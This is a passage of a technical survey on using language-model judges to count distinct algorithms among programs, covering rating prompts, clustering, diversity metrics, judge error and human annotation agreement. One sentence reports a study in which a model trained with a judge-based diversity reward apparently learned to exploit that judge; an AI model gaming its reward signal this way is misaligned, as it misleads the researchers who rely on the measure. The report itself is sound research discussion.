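Jangra and Muresan specify the rating for more cases in their prompt. Recursive and iterative versions of the same dynamic program are a "variation". The two programs for the longest increasing subsequence share a recurrence, but one scans earlier numbers and the other searches a tree. They should be rated "distinct", because the prompt lists "different data structures driving different complexity" under that rating.

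The prompt leaves other cases ambiguous. It lists "equivalent traversal orders" as a variation, which would cover breadth-first and depth-first search when the order of visits doesn't matter. But that depends on the problem, and the prompt doesn't include the problem statement. The top two ratings also overlap. A program that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop and one that uses the formula n(n+1)/2 could be rated "distinct", because one is brute force and the other is optimised, or "very distinct", because their running times grow differently and the formula uses a mathematical identity.

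The overlap at the top is harmless if a researcher only wants to know whether the algorithms are the same. The choice of where to divide the scale matters much more, because it can change the result substantially even when the ratings stay the same. Jangra and Muresan report the combined ratings of three models for 14,195 pairs: 4,465 identical, 2,880 variation, 4,318 distinct and 2,532 very distinct. If "distinct" and "very distinct" count as different algorithms, 48% of the pairs are different. Counting "variation" as well raises the share to 69%, and counting only "very distinct" lowers it to 18%. These pairs come mostly from a search for dissimilar programs, so the percentages don't describe ordinary pairs.

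Besides the rating and the justification, the model must give its best guess at each program's complexity. A researcher can then check whether these guesses contradict the rating. For instance, a pair cannot be "identical" under the prompt's definition if the model says one program's running time grows in proportion to n and the other's in proportion to n².

### Labelling one program at a time

Labelling each program separately, as in *PRISM*, takes one call per program. The labels have the same meaning across problems, so a researcher can ask how often a model uses dynamic programming in general. The result depends heavily on the list of labels.

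Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 label programs from two kinds of list, without showing it the problem each program was written for. The first kind is a list of 34 Codeforces tags, such as "greedy", "geometry" and "two pointers". They collected these tags from the problems in a dataset, so the tags originally described problems rather than individual programs. The second kind consists of two lists drawn from Wikipedia and GPT-4's suggestions. One has ten algorithm labels, such as "Sorting Algorithms" and "Recursion", plus "Others", and the other is a similar list for data structures.

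A program can have several labels, so the researcher also needs a way to compare sets of labels. Wu and colleagues use the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels two programs share divided by the number of different labels they have between them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If one program has the labels "sorting" and "greedy" and another has "sorting" and "dynamic programming", they share one of three distinct labels, so the index is 1/3.

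The ten labels are too coarse for some differences and too sensitive to others. Insertion sort and bubble sort would probably both get only the label "Sorting Algorithms", for an index of 1. Recursive bubble sort would probably also get "Recursion", so its index with iterative bubble sort would be 1/2. The index would then be higher for two different algorithms than for two versions of the same one.

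With a longer list of labels, the model can make finer distinctions. The 39 labels in *PRISM* include Kadane's algorithm, which finds the stretch of an array with the largest sum, and the sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. But the labels overlap, so a program that uses breadth-first search fits both "Graph Traversal" and "Breadth-First Search". If the model gives one such program the first label and another program the second, the software will count two algorithms instead of one.

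This list has no "other" option. The instructions tell the model to choose the closest label if none fits exactly, so a program whose method is missing from the list gets the label of a different method. The model may also give several labels to a program that combines techniques. The prompt's sample reply, for example, labels one program both "Dynamic Programming" and "Recursion & Backtracking". If the software counts every label, that program adds two algorithms to the total.

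The Bell number programs show the consequences. *PRISM* prints one correct program for each of the three types it found and calls the types dynamic programming, memoised recursion (recursion that stores its earlier results) and combinatorial summation. All three programs use the same recurrence:

B(n) = the sum, over k from 0 to n − 1, of C(n − 1, k) × B(k).

This works because any one of the n things belongs to a group, and some number k of the other n − 1 things are outside that group. There are C(n − 1, k) ways to choose those k things and B(k) ways to divide them into groups. Summing over k for n = 3 gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. The programs for dynamic programming and combinatorial summation compute the values in the same order and differ only in how they write the sum. Under the written rules of Spangher and colleagues, all three programs would count as the same algorithm. According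 to the labelling prompt, programs with stored results belong under dynamic programming.

The opposite mistake occurs in the same example. The baseline model produced one correct program, which uses a different recurrence. It counts the ways to make one group, two groups and so on, and adds them up. For n = 3, this gives 1 + 3 + 1 = 5. *PRISM* finds only two types of algorithm in that model's programs, combinatorial summation and dynamic programming, so this program must share a label with a program that uses the other recurrence.

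Jangra and Muresan try to control granularity by giving each program labels of three kinds. Their ontology, or organised list of categories, contains 13 paradigms, 64 techniques and 22 data structures. The labelling prompt does include the problem statement, and it allows up to 8,000 characters of code. One pair of programs for the same problem got these labels:

| | Paradigm | Technique | Data structures |
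|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | greedy | prefix sums | vector |
| Program B | dynamic programming | two-dimensional dynamic programming | matrix, vector |

Prefix sums are running totals of a list, and a vector is C++'s resizable array. Jangra and Muresan call this difference strong diversity because the programs use different paradigms. Medium diversity means the same paradigm but different techniques, and weak diversity means only the data structures differ. A researcher can therefore decide after the labelling which of these levels count as a different algorithm.

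The levels are not clear-cut, because a program can have more than one paradigm. Of the 428 pairs with strong diversity in the test set, 274 have no paradigm in common and 154 have different but overlapping sets. An overlapping pair counts as different under a rule that requires identical sets, but as the same under a rule that requires only one shared label. Jangra and Muresan use the second rule when they test whether a model has reproduced a human solution.

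Pairwise judges had selected all 7,623 pairs in the final dataset as using different algorithms, but in 675 of them the two programs have exactly the same labels from the list of 99. In some of these pairs, the programs may use different recurrences that the list has no names for. In others, the judges may have been wrong. The labels alone are not enough to tell these cases apart. The model could suggest labels outside the list, but Jangra and Muresan discarded those suggestions, which kept the categories tidy but lost information about what the list was missing.

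Projects that state explicit rules for how finely to distinguish algorithms don't all use the same ones. The people who checked training data for *PRISM* by hand were told to count recursive and iterative solutions as distinct methods, whereas Jangra and Muresan treat recursive and iterative versions of the same dynamic program as only a variation. Counts from the two projects are therefore not comparable, even if the labels are accurate.

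Pairwise verdicts work better than labels for deciding whether two solutions to one problem share a core idea, because they can reflect a difference that has no name. For large collections and comparisons across problems, labels work better. The annotation scheme of *Idea First, Code Later* uses both. The annotator first tags the official solution from a list, adding new tags if the list is inadequate, and summarises the core idea in about 40 words. The annotator then decides whether a correct model-written editorial has the same core idea. The tags can be used for statistics, and the summary records the idea that the editorial was compared with.

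### Cutting the number of calls

Judging every pair quickly becomes expensive. Each of 100 programs can be paired with 99 others, which gives 9,900 combinations, but this counts every pair twice. The number of pairs is therefore

100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950.

Comparing every pair among 200 programs takes 19,900 comparisons, about four times as many as for 100 programs. Labelling 100 programs individually takes only 100 calls. A single prompt could also hold a set of programs, as Hu and colleagues do with eight attempts at a time, but 100 programs would make the prompt very long.

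Chon and colleagues saved money by using each program in only one pair. For ten programs, that means 5 verdicts instead of 45. This is enough to estimate average similarity, but not to count the different algorithms among the ten programs, because most pairs are never compared.

Jangra and Muresan faced a much larger task. After removing unsuitable problems, they had 9,193 left, with an average of 176 correct C++ programs each, which makes at least 142 million pairs. Judging every pair at ten verdicts a second would take more than five months. But they only wanted to find two human programs with different algorithms for each problem, so they could use measures that take less compute to choose which pairs to judge.

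One measure is the similarity of the programs' code embeddings, and the other compares their program dependency graphs. In these graphs, each node is an operation, and the links show which operations control whether others run and which values pass between them. For example, in a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n, the loop controls whether the line `total = total + i` runs, and `total = 0` provides the starting value. Jangra and Muresan replaced variable names and numbers in the graphs with placeholders, so that renaming `total` to `s` would not affect the comparison.

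For each measure, they chose a spread-out selection of programs by a method called farthest-first traversal:

1. Start with the most central program, the one with the smallest total distance to all the others.
2. Find the program that is farthest from everything chosen so far, and add it.
3. Repeat until another program would barely improve the coverage.

If the programs were the points 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 on a line, the method would start with 2, then add 10 and then 0. Every point would then be within 1 of a chosen point, so a fourth choice would add little.

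They chose ten programs per problem this way using the graphs and six using the embeddings, then added five at random. Some programs were chosen more than once, so a typical problem had 19 distinct programs. They then ranked the pairs by the average of the two similarity measures and took the three least similar pairs, with no program in more than one of them. Only these pairs went to the model judges. With up to three judges per pair, a problem needed at most nine calls. Judging every pair once would have taken 17,020 calls for a problem with 185 programs, the median number.

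The filter can remove pairs that a judge would have rated as different. Breadth-first and depth-first search, for example, can look almost identical in code, so both measures are likely to score them as similar, and the pair may never reach a judge. The filter also lets through many pairs that use the same algorithm. Of the 14,195 rated pairs, 31% were rated "identical", even though most had come through the filter. These errors are acceptable for building a dataset, since a problem needs only one good pair, but the missed pairs would be a serious flaw when counting all the algorithms in a set.

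To measure diversity, Jangra and Muresan therefore trained the embedding model on the judges' ratings, so that programs the judges had called different would get less similar lists of numbers. The trained model processes each program once, and comparing two lists takes almost no time. This made it practical to study 24 models with 50 programs each on 1,000 problems, or up to 29.4 million pairs. However, the trained model only approximates the judges' ratings, so it can add its own errors to theirs.

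### Combining several judges

A researcher can ask the same model several times or ask several models. Repeating the question is useful only if the answers can vary, which depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. Wu and colleagues set it to 0, so the model always picks the most likely next word and should give nearly the same answer every time. At a higher temperature, repeating the question shows which verdicts are unstable, but a majority vote won't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently.

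Different models may make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each give the right pairwise verdict 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

So the ensemble would be right about 90% of the time. If the judges all made their mistakes on the same pairs, it would be right only 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

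When the first two judges agree on "same" or "different", they already form a majority, so the third can't change the verdict. In the example, the first two agree on 68% of pairs, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. Calling the third judge only for the remaining 32% gives the same verdicts as always calling all three, with an average of 2.32 calls per pair instead of 3.

Jangra and Muresan use this design to select their pairs. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini judge each pair, and Claude Haiku 4.5 breaks ties. These are inexpensive models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Using models from three companies makes it less likely that the judges share every weakness, but it doesn't make their errors independent, because all three receive the same shortened programs and the same prompt, which doesn't define "meaningfully different".

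A tie-breaker may also fail to produce a majority when there are four ratings instead of two. For example, the three judges might answer "variation", "distinct" and "very distinct". One solution is to take the middle rating, "distinct". Another is to turn each rating into "same" or "different" before voting, which here gives two votes to one for "different". Both solutions rely on the ratings having an order, which algorithm labels lack. If three models label a program "greedy", "simulation" and "brute force", there is no middle answer, and a fourth model may just add another label.

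## From verdicts to a count of distinct algorithms

Suppose a model has written ten correct programs for one problem, and a judge can label any two of them "same" or "different". To count the distinct algorithms, a researcher has to use these verdicts to group the programs and then summarise the groups in a number. Judge errors can change that number a lot, even when the judge is right about most pairs.

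### Grouping the programs

Lee and colleagues group programs in four steps:

1. Draw a program at random from those not yet in a group.
2. Ask the judge to compare it with every other ungrouped program.
3. Put the program and all its matches into one group and set them aside.
4. Repeat until every program is in a group.

The number of groups is the estimated number of algorithms. This procedure, known as the Pivot algorithm, is a standard way to group items using "same" and "different" answers. *Efficient Correlation Clustering Methods for Large Consensus Clustering Instances* (2023) attributes its popularity to its speed and simplicity. If ten programs fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1 and the judge makes no mistakes, the procedure takes between 11 and 23 comparisons, depending on the order of the draws, whereas judging every pair takes 45. If all ten programs use different algorithms, the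 procedure also takes 45.

The order of the draws can also change the count. Take the three password-counting programs: A loops through all the combinations, B generates them with a library function, and C computes N³. The judge called A and C different, and B and C similar. Lee and colleagues give no verdict for A and B, but both programs generate every combination, so suppose the judge calls them similar too. The procedure can then end in three ways:

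| First program drawn | Groups | Count | Verdict that the groups contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A and B; C | 2 | B and C are similar |
| B | A, B and C | 1 | A and C are different |
| C | B and C; A | 2 | A and B are similar |

The average count is 1.67, although the verdicts are the same each time. No grouping can agree with all three verdicts. *Correlation Clustering with Same-Cluster Queries Bounded by Optimal Cost* (2019) points out that in such a triangle, the procedure always gets one pair wrong, the two items it did not draw first.

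One alternative is transitive closure, which puts two programs in the same group whenever a chain of "same" verdicts connects them. The order then has no effect, and A, B and C always form one group. But transitive closure would also put all 1,000 sorting programs in the chain of tiny changes from mergesort to insertion sort in one group. Researchers who match database records face the same choice when they decide which entries describe the same person. According to *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (2026), a single false match can join two unrelated groups under transitive closure, while comparing each record only with a group's representative leaves too many groups. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026) also notes that a method with one central record per group produces more groups than transitive closure does.

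A researcher could also show the judge a whole group and ask whether a new program belongs in it, but the judge may then accept weaker matches as the group grows. *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* finds this effect in language models that match records. Lee and colleagues avoid the problem because their judge sees only two programs at a time.

### DA@K and the effective number of algorithms

A hundred programs will usually contain more algorithms than ten programs from the same source, so raw group counts are only comparable between samples of equal size. Lee and colleagues therefore compute DA@K, the number of distinct algorithms that one can expect among K programs drawn at random from the N available. A group of s programs goes unrepresented if all K draws come from the other N − s programs. Subtracting the chance of this from 1 and adding up over all the groups gives

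DA@K = Σ [1 − C(N − s, K) / C(N, K)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

Take the ten programs in groups of 7, 2 and 1, with K = 5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to draw five programs. The group of seven is in every draw, because only three programs lie outside it. The group of two is missing from C(8, 5) = 56 draws and the single program from C(9, 5) = 126. So

DA@5 = 1 + (1 − 56/252) + (1 − 126/252) ≈ 2.28.

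Lee and colleagues plot DA@K for K from 1 to 25 and also report the average height of the curve, which they call NAUADC.

Their other measure is the effective number of algorithms, EA. If p is the share of programs in each group, then

EA = exp(−Σ p ln p).

For shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the sum is 0.802 and EA is about 2.23, so the ten programs are about as diverse as a set that uses 2.23 algorithms equally often. If the groups had 4, 3 and 3 programs instead, EA would rise to 2.97 and DA@5 to 2.81, although there would still be three groups. EA has no correction for sample size, so it tends to be lower for small samples, which often miss rare algorithms.

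### The Vendi score

DA@K and EA both require a yes-or-no decision about each pair. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from ecology, takes graded similarities and needs no groups. For n programs, one writes the similarity of every pair into an n × n matrix, with 1 for each program's similarity to itself, and divides all the entries by n. The matrix has n eigenvalues, numbers that describe how its entries are structured. With a suitable similarity measure they are never negative, and they always add up to 1, so they can take the place of the group shares in the formula for EA:

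Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ).

If similarity is 1 within each group of programs and 0 between groups, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the programs. The groups of 7, 2 and 1 then score 2.23 again. For two programs with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The score is 2 when s = 0, 1.75 when s = 0.5 and 1 when s = 1.

The exponential of the entropy, which both EA and the Vendi score use, is one of the indices that ecologists call Hill numbers. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the other Hill numbers to graded similarities in the same way. Hill numbers differ in how much weight they give to rare species, or here to rare algorithms.

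The Vendi score needs no cut-off between "same" and "different" and does not depend on order, but a change in the score is hard to interpret. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 diversity measures on sets of 10,000 items, varying either the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how far apart the categories were. The Vendi score was among the better measures, but it responded to all three changes, and no measure responded to only one. On sentences from Wikipedia, the average correlation between its ranking of the sets and the correct ranking was 0.77, and some of the results changed with the embedding model. The tests did not include code, but if the results carry over, a higher score could mean more algorithms, a more even use of them, or algorithms that are less alike.

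### How judge errors move the count

Consider 25 programs that all use the same algorithm, and a judge that wrongly answers "different" in 5% of comparisons, independently each time. Lee and colleagues' procedure compares the first program with the other 24. It finds a single group only if all 24 verdicts are right, which has a probability of

0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29.

So a judge that is right 95% of the time has a 71% chance of producing at least one spurious group, and the procedure finds 1.73 groups on average instead of one. With 100 programs, the chance of a spurious group rises to 99.4%. If the count keeps growing with the sample, the growth may therefore come from both new algorithms and new errors.

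EA is less sensitive to this kind of error. If the judge separates one of the 25 programs from the rest, the number of groups doubles from 1 to 2, but EA rises only from 1 to 1.18 because the extra group is small.

False "same" verdicts lower the count, mostly by removing rare algorithms. An algorithm used by ten programs still forms a group after a few wrong verdicts, but one used by a single program is lost if the judge matches that program with another group. Programs from small groups also tend to be drawn late, and a program starts a new group only if the judge finds it different from every group already formed. If five groups form first and the judge wrongly answers "same" 10% of the time, a lone program has a 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, chance of being put in one of them. In the example with groups of 7, 2 and 1, losing the single program to the largest group lowers DA@5 from 2.28 to 1.78 and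 EA from 2.23 to 1.65. Neither measure then counts the unusual solution, which is often what the researcher was looking for.

If both error rates are the same for all programs, comparing a varied set with a uniform one will tend to understate the difference, because false "same" verdicts shrink the varied set's count and false "different" verdicts inflate the uniform set's. The bias is more serious when the judge errs more often on one source than on another. This can happen because human solutions come from many people with different habits, while one model's programs tend to look alike. Suppose 25 human programs and 25 model programs all use the same algorithm, and the judge gives a false "different" for 10% of the human pairs and 2% of the model's. The chance of a spurious second group is then 92% for the humans and 38% for the model, so the humans will usually seem more diverse even though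 they are not.

Real errors are also not independent. A judge that misreads one unusual program may call it different from all the others, which adds only one group, however many verdicts are wrong. Researchers can use known error rates to correct the overall share of "different" verdicts, but the number of groups also depends on which pairs the judge got wrong.

### What the counts show about humans and models

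With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the judge, Lee and colleagues compared correct human and model-written solutions to problems in APPS. For introductory problems from AtCoder, 25 human solutions contained about three algorithms on average, and 25 model solutions about two. The effective number of algorithms was also higher for humans at every level of difficulty. The table gives it for two of the models, a compressed version of the open model Deepseek Coder 33B and OpenAI's GPT-4o:

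| Problems | Human | Deepseek Coder 33B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder, introductory | 2.08 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| AtCoder, interview | 2.82 | 1.61 | 1.33 |
| Codeforces, introductory | 2.31 | 1.72 | 1.38 |
| Codeforces, interview | 2.20 | 1.65 | 1.35 |

GPT-4o solved more of the problems than Deepseek Coder but used fewer algorithms. Some of the difference in algorithms may come from sample size, because Lee and colleagues generated 100 programs per problem with the open models and 20 with OpenAI's. Sample size alone is unlikely to explain the gap between GPT-4o and humans on Codeforces, where the average problem had about 18 human solutions.

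Judge error is a more serious concern. Lee and colleagues inspected the human solutions to introductory problems and found that most use the same algorithm. The EA could still be 2.08, for example if 80% of the programs use one algorithm and the rest are spread over four others. But even if a large set of programs all use one algorithm, a judge that wrongly answers "different" in about 24% of comparisons will give an EA of 2.08, and an error rate of about 13% will give 1.55. In principle, a judge that errs about twice as often on human code could therefore produce the whole difference between humans and Deepseek Coder on the introductory AtCoder problems. There is no evidence that this happened, but the available human check cannot rule it out. Lee and colleagues had human participants check a sample of verdicts, but grouped the pairs by edit distance and not by who wrote the programs.

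They also tried two ways to get more variety from models. Pooling the solutions of three models raised EA on introductory Codeforces problems from 1.72, for the best single model, to 1.92, but made almost no difference on AtCoder. Raising the temperature generally increased the number of algorithms among the correct programs, but at the highest setting, 1.4, the number dropped sharply on Codeforces problems, probably because the model produced fewer correct programs.

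The clearest evidence that the count depends on the judge comes from mathematics. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used two judges to group the solutions of the same small model, then calculated the expected number of approaches among 16 correct solutions, the same idea as DA@16. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found 2.30 approaches per problem, and the open model Qwen3.5-35B found 2.03. After ordinary training for correctness, the counts were 1.79 and 1.70. Both judges found fewer approaches after training despite giving different counts, which suggests that comparisons are more reliable than the counts themselves.

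Jangra and Muresan used the Vendi score to compare the diversity of solutions from humans and 24 models. Human solutions scored 14.27 on average. Under plain sampling, in which each attempt is generated independently from the same prompt, the most diverse model was Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 4.84. The comparison favored the model because its sample was larger, with 42.8 correct programs per problem against 26.6 for humans. With samples of equal size, the model scored 4.18 and humans scored 13.29, which puts the model at 31% of the human score.

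The similarities between these programs come from the embedding model that Jangra and Muresan trained on their three judges' ratings, not from judges comparing the programs directly. Measured against the majority rating of six judges, including those three, the model has an AUC of 0.727. Given one pair that the majority rated different and one that the majority rated the same, it ranks the two pairs correctly about 73% of the time.

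The human score of 14.27 is not a literal number of algorithms. It would mean more than one algorithm for every two human solutions, whereas Lee and colleagues found about three among 25, though on different problems and in another programming language. The score differs from a count partly because the embedding model gives graded similarities. Jangra and Muresan also ran the model on Zhang and Lu's hand-made pairs of Python programs, where it gave an average similarity of 0.87 to pairs with the same steps and 0.65 to pairs of different sorting or shortest-path algorithms. At these similarities, two programs with the same algorithm have a Vendi score of 1.27 instead of 1, and two with different algorithms have a score of 1.59 instead of 2. If 25 programs all used one algorithm and every pair scored 0.87, the Vendi score would be about 2.2. If they used 25 different algorithms and every pair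 scored 0.65, it would be only 5.5. The score is therefore more useful for ranking sets of programs than for counting the algorithms in them.

A model's score depends heavily on how it is prompted. Jangra and Muresan asked the open model Gemma 4 31B to write a solution, then showed it its earlier solutions and asked for a fundamentally different approach. They ran ten such chains of five programs for each problem. With samples matched in size to the human ones, this raised the model's score from 4.14 to 8.83. On the 412 problems with at least 25 correct solutions each from humans and the model, its score was 70.5% of the human score. The pooled ordinary outputs of all 24 models scored only 6.69. So the model could produce many approaches that rarely appear under plain sampling.

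Other studies are also starting to use equal sample sizes. *The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods for mathematics by counting strategies among equal numbers of correct solutions. Otherwise, a model that solves more problems would also tend to seem more inventive.

### Using the groups to train a model

The training method in *Rewarding the Rare* has to group the attempts at every problem at every step, so Hu and colleagues have the judge sort all eight attempts in one call. Two more calls only convert the answer into a list of group numbers. Comparing every pair would take 28 calls. The prompt also requires the judge to put each attempt in exactly one group, which rules out contradictions like the one between the password programs, although the groups can still be wrong.

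The groups then change each attempt's advantage, which tells the training procedure how strongly to encourage or discourage that attempt. In the usual method, the advantage is the attempt's reward minus the average reward of the eight, divided by their standard deviation. Hu and colleagues divide the result by f^α, where f is the size of the attempt's group and α sets the strength of the effect:

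advantage = (reward − average) / (standard deviation × f^α).

Suppose seven of the eight attempts at x² − 5x + 6 = 0 use the quadratic formula, two of those seven contain an error, and the eighth attempt factors the expression correctly. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt therefore starts with an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one with −1.73. With α = 1, dividing by seven, the number of attempts that use the quadratic formula, lowers the advantage of the correct ones among them to 0.08, while the factoring attempt stays at 0.58.

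If all eight attempts are correct, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the formula gives the rare strategy no encouragement. Dividing by group size also shrinks negative advantages as well as positive ones. A wrong attempt in the group of seven has its advantage reduced from −1.73 to −0.25, while a wrong attempt alone in its group keeps the full −1.73. The method therefore discourages failed rare strategies more than failed common ones, even though it encourages rare strategies that work.

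If the judge split the seven attempts into groups of four and three because their layout differed, the correct attempts would get 0.14 or 0.19 instead of 0.08. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that grouping attempts wrongly can distort the signal.

None of their tests involved code. The judge was a larger model from the same family as the one in training, such as Qwen2.5-72B for Qwen2.5-7B. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, they measured how often at least one of k attempts was right and averaged this over k from 1 to 64. The result was 0.160 with their method, 0.116 with ordinary training and 0.131 with no further training. The gains in physics and medicine were smaller. They also ran a small test that did not rely on the judge that supplied the training signal. They collected human solutions to 20 AIME problems and checked by hand how many of the human methods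 appeared among a model's 32 attempts. The model trained with their method covered more of these methods than the model with no further training on four problems, and the same number on the other 16.

Lee, Kim and colleagues tried a similar reward, also in mathematics, but it failed. A second judge found fewer approaches than after ordinary training, apparently because the model had learned to exploit the first judge. For code, Le Bronnec and colleagues use the plagiarism detector JPlag instead of a model judge, and penalise programs that it finds too similar to one another. This generally improved the chance of solving a problem within a limited number of attempts. But JPlag measures similarity between implementations, so a model can also avoid the penalty by writing the same algorithm in a different way.

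## Human labels and how far annotators agree with one another

Judge errors can distort a count of algorithms, so researchers check how often a judge is wrong by comparing its verdicts with labels from people who have read the same programs. These annotators also disagree with one another, so the agreement among them serves as the human-human baseline for the judge. If two competent programmers give different answers for a quarter of the pairs, a judge that differs from each of them on a quarter may be doing as well as a person would.

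### Making the reference set

The choice of pairs limits which of the judge's errors researchers can find. If they label only pairs that the judge called "different", they will miss any pairs it wrongly called "same". A random sample avoids this problem but may contain very few pairs of one kind, since most human solutions to an easy problem use the same algorithm. Researchers can instead sample a fixed number of pairs from each of the judge's two verdicts and correct for how common each verdict is.

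Several pairs from one problem also provide less information than the same number of pairs from different problems. Lee, Kim and colleagues asked people whether two correct solutions to a mathematics problem use the same approach. They took 80 pairs from 20 problems, so an annotator who misunderstood one problem could mislabel all four of its pairs.

Annotators must be able to understand the material. Lee, Kim and colleagues required a degree in an engineering-related field. For *GENIE* (2026), a measure of novelty, four freelancers judged similarity at $150 for 1,500 labels. That is ten cents per label, which is too little to pay for a proper comparison of two contest programs. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), Do, Nguyen and colleagues paid people $50 an hour to read logs of coding agents. At that rate, three annotators each spending ten minutes per pair on 100 pairs would cost $2,500.

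Jangra and Muresan collected no human labels for their dataset. The two C++ programs in each pair are at least 1,800 edits apart on average. The researchers point out that human agreement dropped sharply beyond 500 edits in the study by Lee, Chon and colleagues.

Next, the researchers write down the criterion in a codebook. A good codebook defines each label, lists the evidence the label requires, and includes borderline examples. The codebook in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) does this for mistakes that models make when repairing programs.

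A pilot shows whether people can apply the rules. For *TerraProbe* (2026), a study of faulty security fixes, three annotators tested the codebook on 10 cases before the main round so that the researchers could still change it. *GENIE* used its pilot to choose annotators, keeping only people whose labels fitted the guidelines. This makes the labels more consistent, but agreement is then measured only among people selected for reading the guidelines the way their writers do. Other programmers might agree less.

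In the main round, the annotators work independently. *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a strict version of this procedure, though its judge grades programs that search code for defects, not whether two programs use the same algorithm. Three annotators each labelled all 600 items without seeing the judge's labels or reasons, which model had produced an item, or whether it had passed. All three agreed on 543 items, and a majority vote settled the other 57.

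With three annotators and two labels there is always a majority. With two annotators, someone has to break the ties, and the reference then depends partly on that person:

- In *LessLeak-Bench* (2025), which labels pairs of code as duplicates or not, a third annotator looks at the two conflicting labels and decides.
- In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, the two annotators meet two more experienced researchers and talk until they agree.
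- Lee, Kim and colleagues settled the disagreements themselves. The annotators had agreed on 80% of the pairs, so for 16 of the 80 the "human" label is the researchers' own.

Whichever method they use, researchers should calculate agreement from the labels people gave before any discussion.

Some annotators will be unable to decide. Do and colleagues tell theirs to mark ambiguous cases of excessive resource use as "no violation". A similar rule for algorithms, such as "when in doubt, answer 'different'", would hide the annotators' doubt and make "different" labels more common. A separate "cannot tell" option records the doubt, but three annotators can then give three different answers, with no majority. If researchers drop those pairs, the remaining ones are easier, and both people and model judges will seem more reliable than they are. Researchers should therefore report how many pairs they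 dropped.

### Blind and assisted labelling

In blind labelling, annotators see the two programs but not the model's verdict. A quicker method is to show them the verdict, often with the model's explanation, and ask whether they accept it.

The quicker method, in which annotators see the judge's verdicts before deciding, can inflate agreement. Suppose an annotator working alone would agree with the judge on 75 of 100 pairs. When shown the verdicts, the annotator accepts 10 of the other 25 because the explanations sound plausible. Agreement rises to 85%, although the judge has not improved. In the password example, someone who first reads the judge's correct remark that both programs count combinations may well accept its incorrect verdict of "same". Agreement among annotators can also rise, because they all see the same verdicts.

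Some of those 10 changes may be improvements, because the annotator may have missed a detail that is in the explanation. The final figure doesn't show which changes were improvements and which were deference. Researchers can learn more about this by collecting blind labels first, then showing annotators the verdicts and recording which labels each annotator changes and why.

Helping annotators makes sense when the aim is accurate training data. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a dataset of preferences between answers, annotators may consult search engines and leading language models under written guidelines, and models check some of the more objective items in advance. Labels made this way are less suitable for testing a model judge, because annotators may have taken their answers from a model similar to the judge.

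### One expert and 22 editorials

*Idea First, Code Later* uses a single annotator, a medallist at the International Olympiad in Informatics who has also competed in the world finals of the ICPC, the main university programming contest. According to the paper, the few people qualified to annotate hard contest problems are mostly competitors at this level, and annotation can take several hours. The expert labelled 22 model-written editorials, two for each of 11 problems from one contest, without knowing which model had written them.

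The expert judged 15 editorials correct. Of these, 11 follow the official approach and 4 use a different one. Some of these decisions were close, judging by the expert's comments. One editorial for a problem about overlapping shapes counts border cells by a different technique. The expert wrote that "most parts are similar" but labeled it "different". The expert wrote that an editorial for another problem "feels like different algo but actually similar" and labeled it "same".

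The instructions allow both choices. The annotator's rubric requires a "same" editorial to match the official solution exactly, for example with an identical recurrence. The model judge's prompt has a looser standard, requiring only the same core idea. Official editorials can also contain more than one algorithm. One presents both a dynamic program and a greedy method, and another describes a quadratic-time solution and leaves the linear-time one as an exercise. The expert labelled a model's linear-time solution to the second problem "different", but a colleague might have counted it as the solution left as an exercise.

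With only one annotator, there is no human-human baseline for how often experts disagree. When the model judge and the expert differ, the judge may be wrong, the expert may have made a mistake, or both answers may be defensible. Having the same expert repeat the labeling some weeks later would at least have shown how stable the labels are.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of program pairs to which two annotators give the same label. Its weakness is that annotators can agree by chance. Two annotators who label every pair by tossing a coin will agree on about half the pairs.

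Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let p be the observed agreement and e the agreement that chance would produce. If annotator A answers "same" with frequency a and annotator B with frequency b, and neither looks at the programs, both answer "same" with probability ab and both answer "different" with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). So

e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

The annotators could exceed chance by at most 1 − e, and they actually exceed it by p − e. Kappa is the ratio of the two:

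κ = (p − e) / (1 − e).

Suppose A and B label 100 pairs. Both answer "same" for 40 and "different" for 35. They split on 25: A alone answers "same" for 15 and B alone for 10. Agreement is 75%. A used "same" 55 times and B 50 times, so e = 0.55 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.50, and

κ = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50.

The annotators achieved half of the possible improvement on chance.

Chance agreement also depends on how many labels there are. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), two people sorted software engineering papers into 22 kinds of problem and, separately, into three kinds of research. They agreed on the kind of problem for 65.9% of the papers and on the kind of research for 86.4%. The kappas are much closer, at 0.62 and 0.68, because chance would produce about 9% agreement in the first task and 57% in the second.

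### When one label is rare

Now suppose that, of the 100 pairs, both annotators label 88 "different" and 2 "same". They disagree on the other 10, and each annotator answers "same" for 5 of them.

| | Balanced labels | Uneven labels |
|---|---|---|
| Both "same" | 40 | 2 |
| Both "different" | 35 | 88 |
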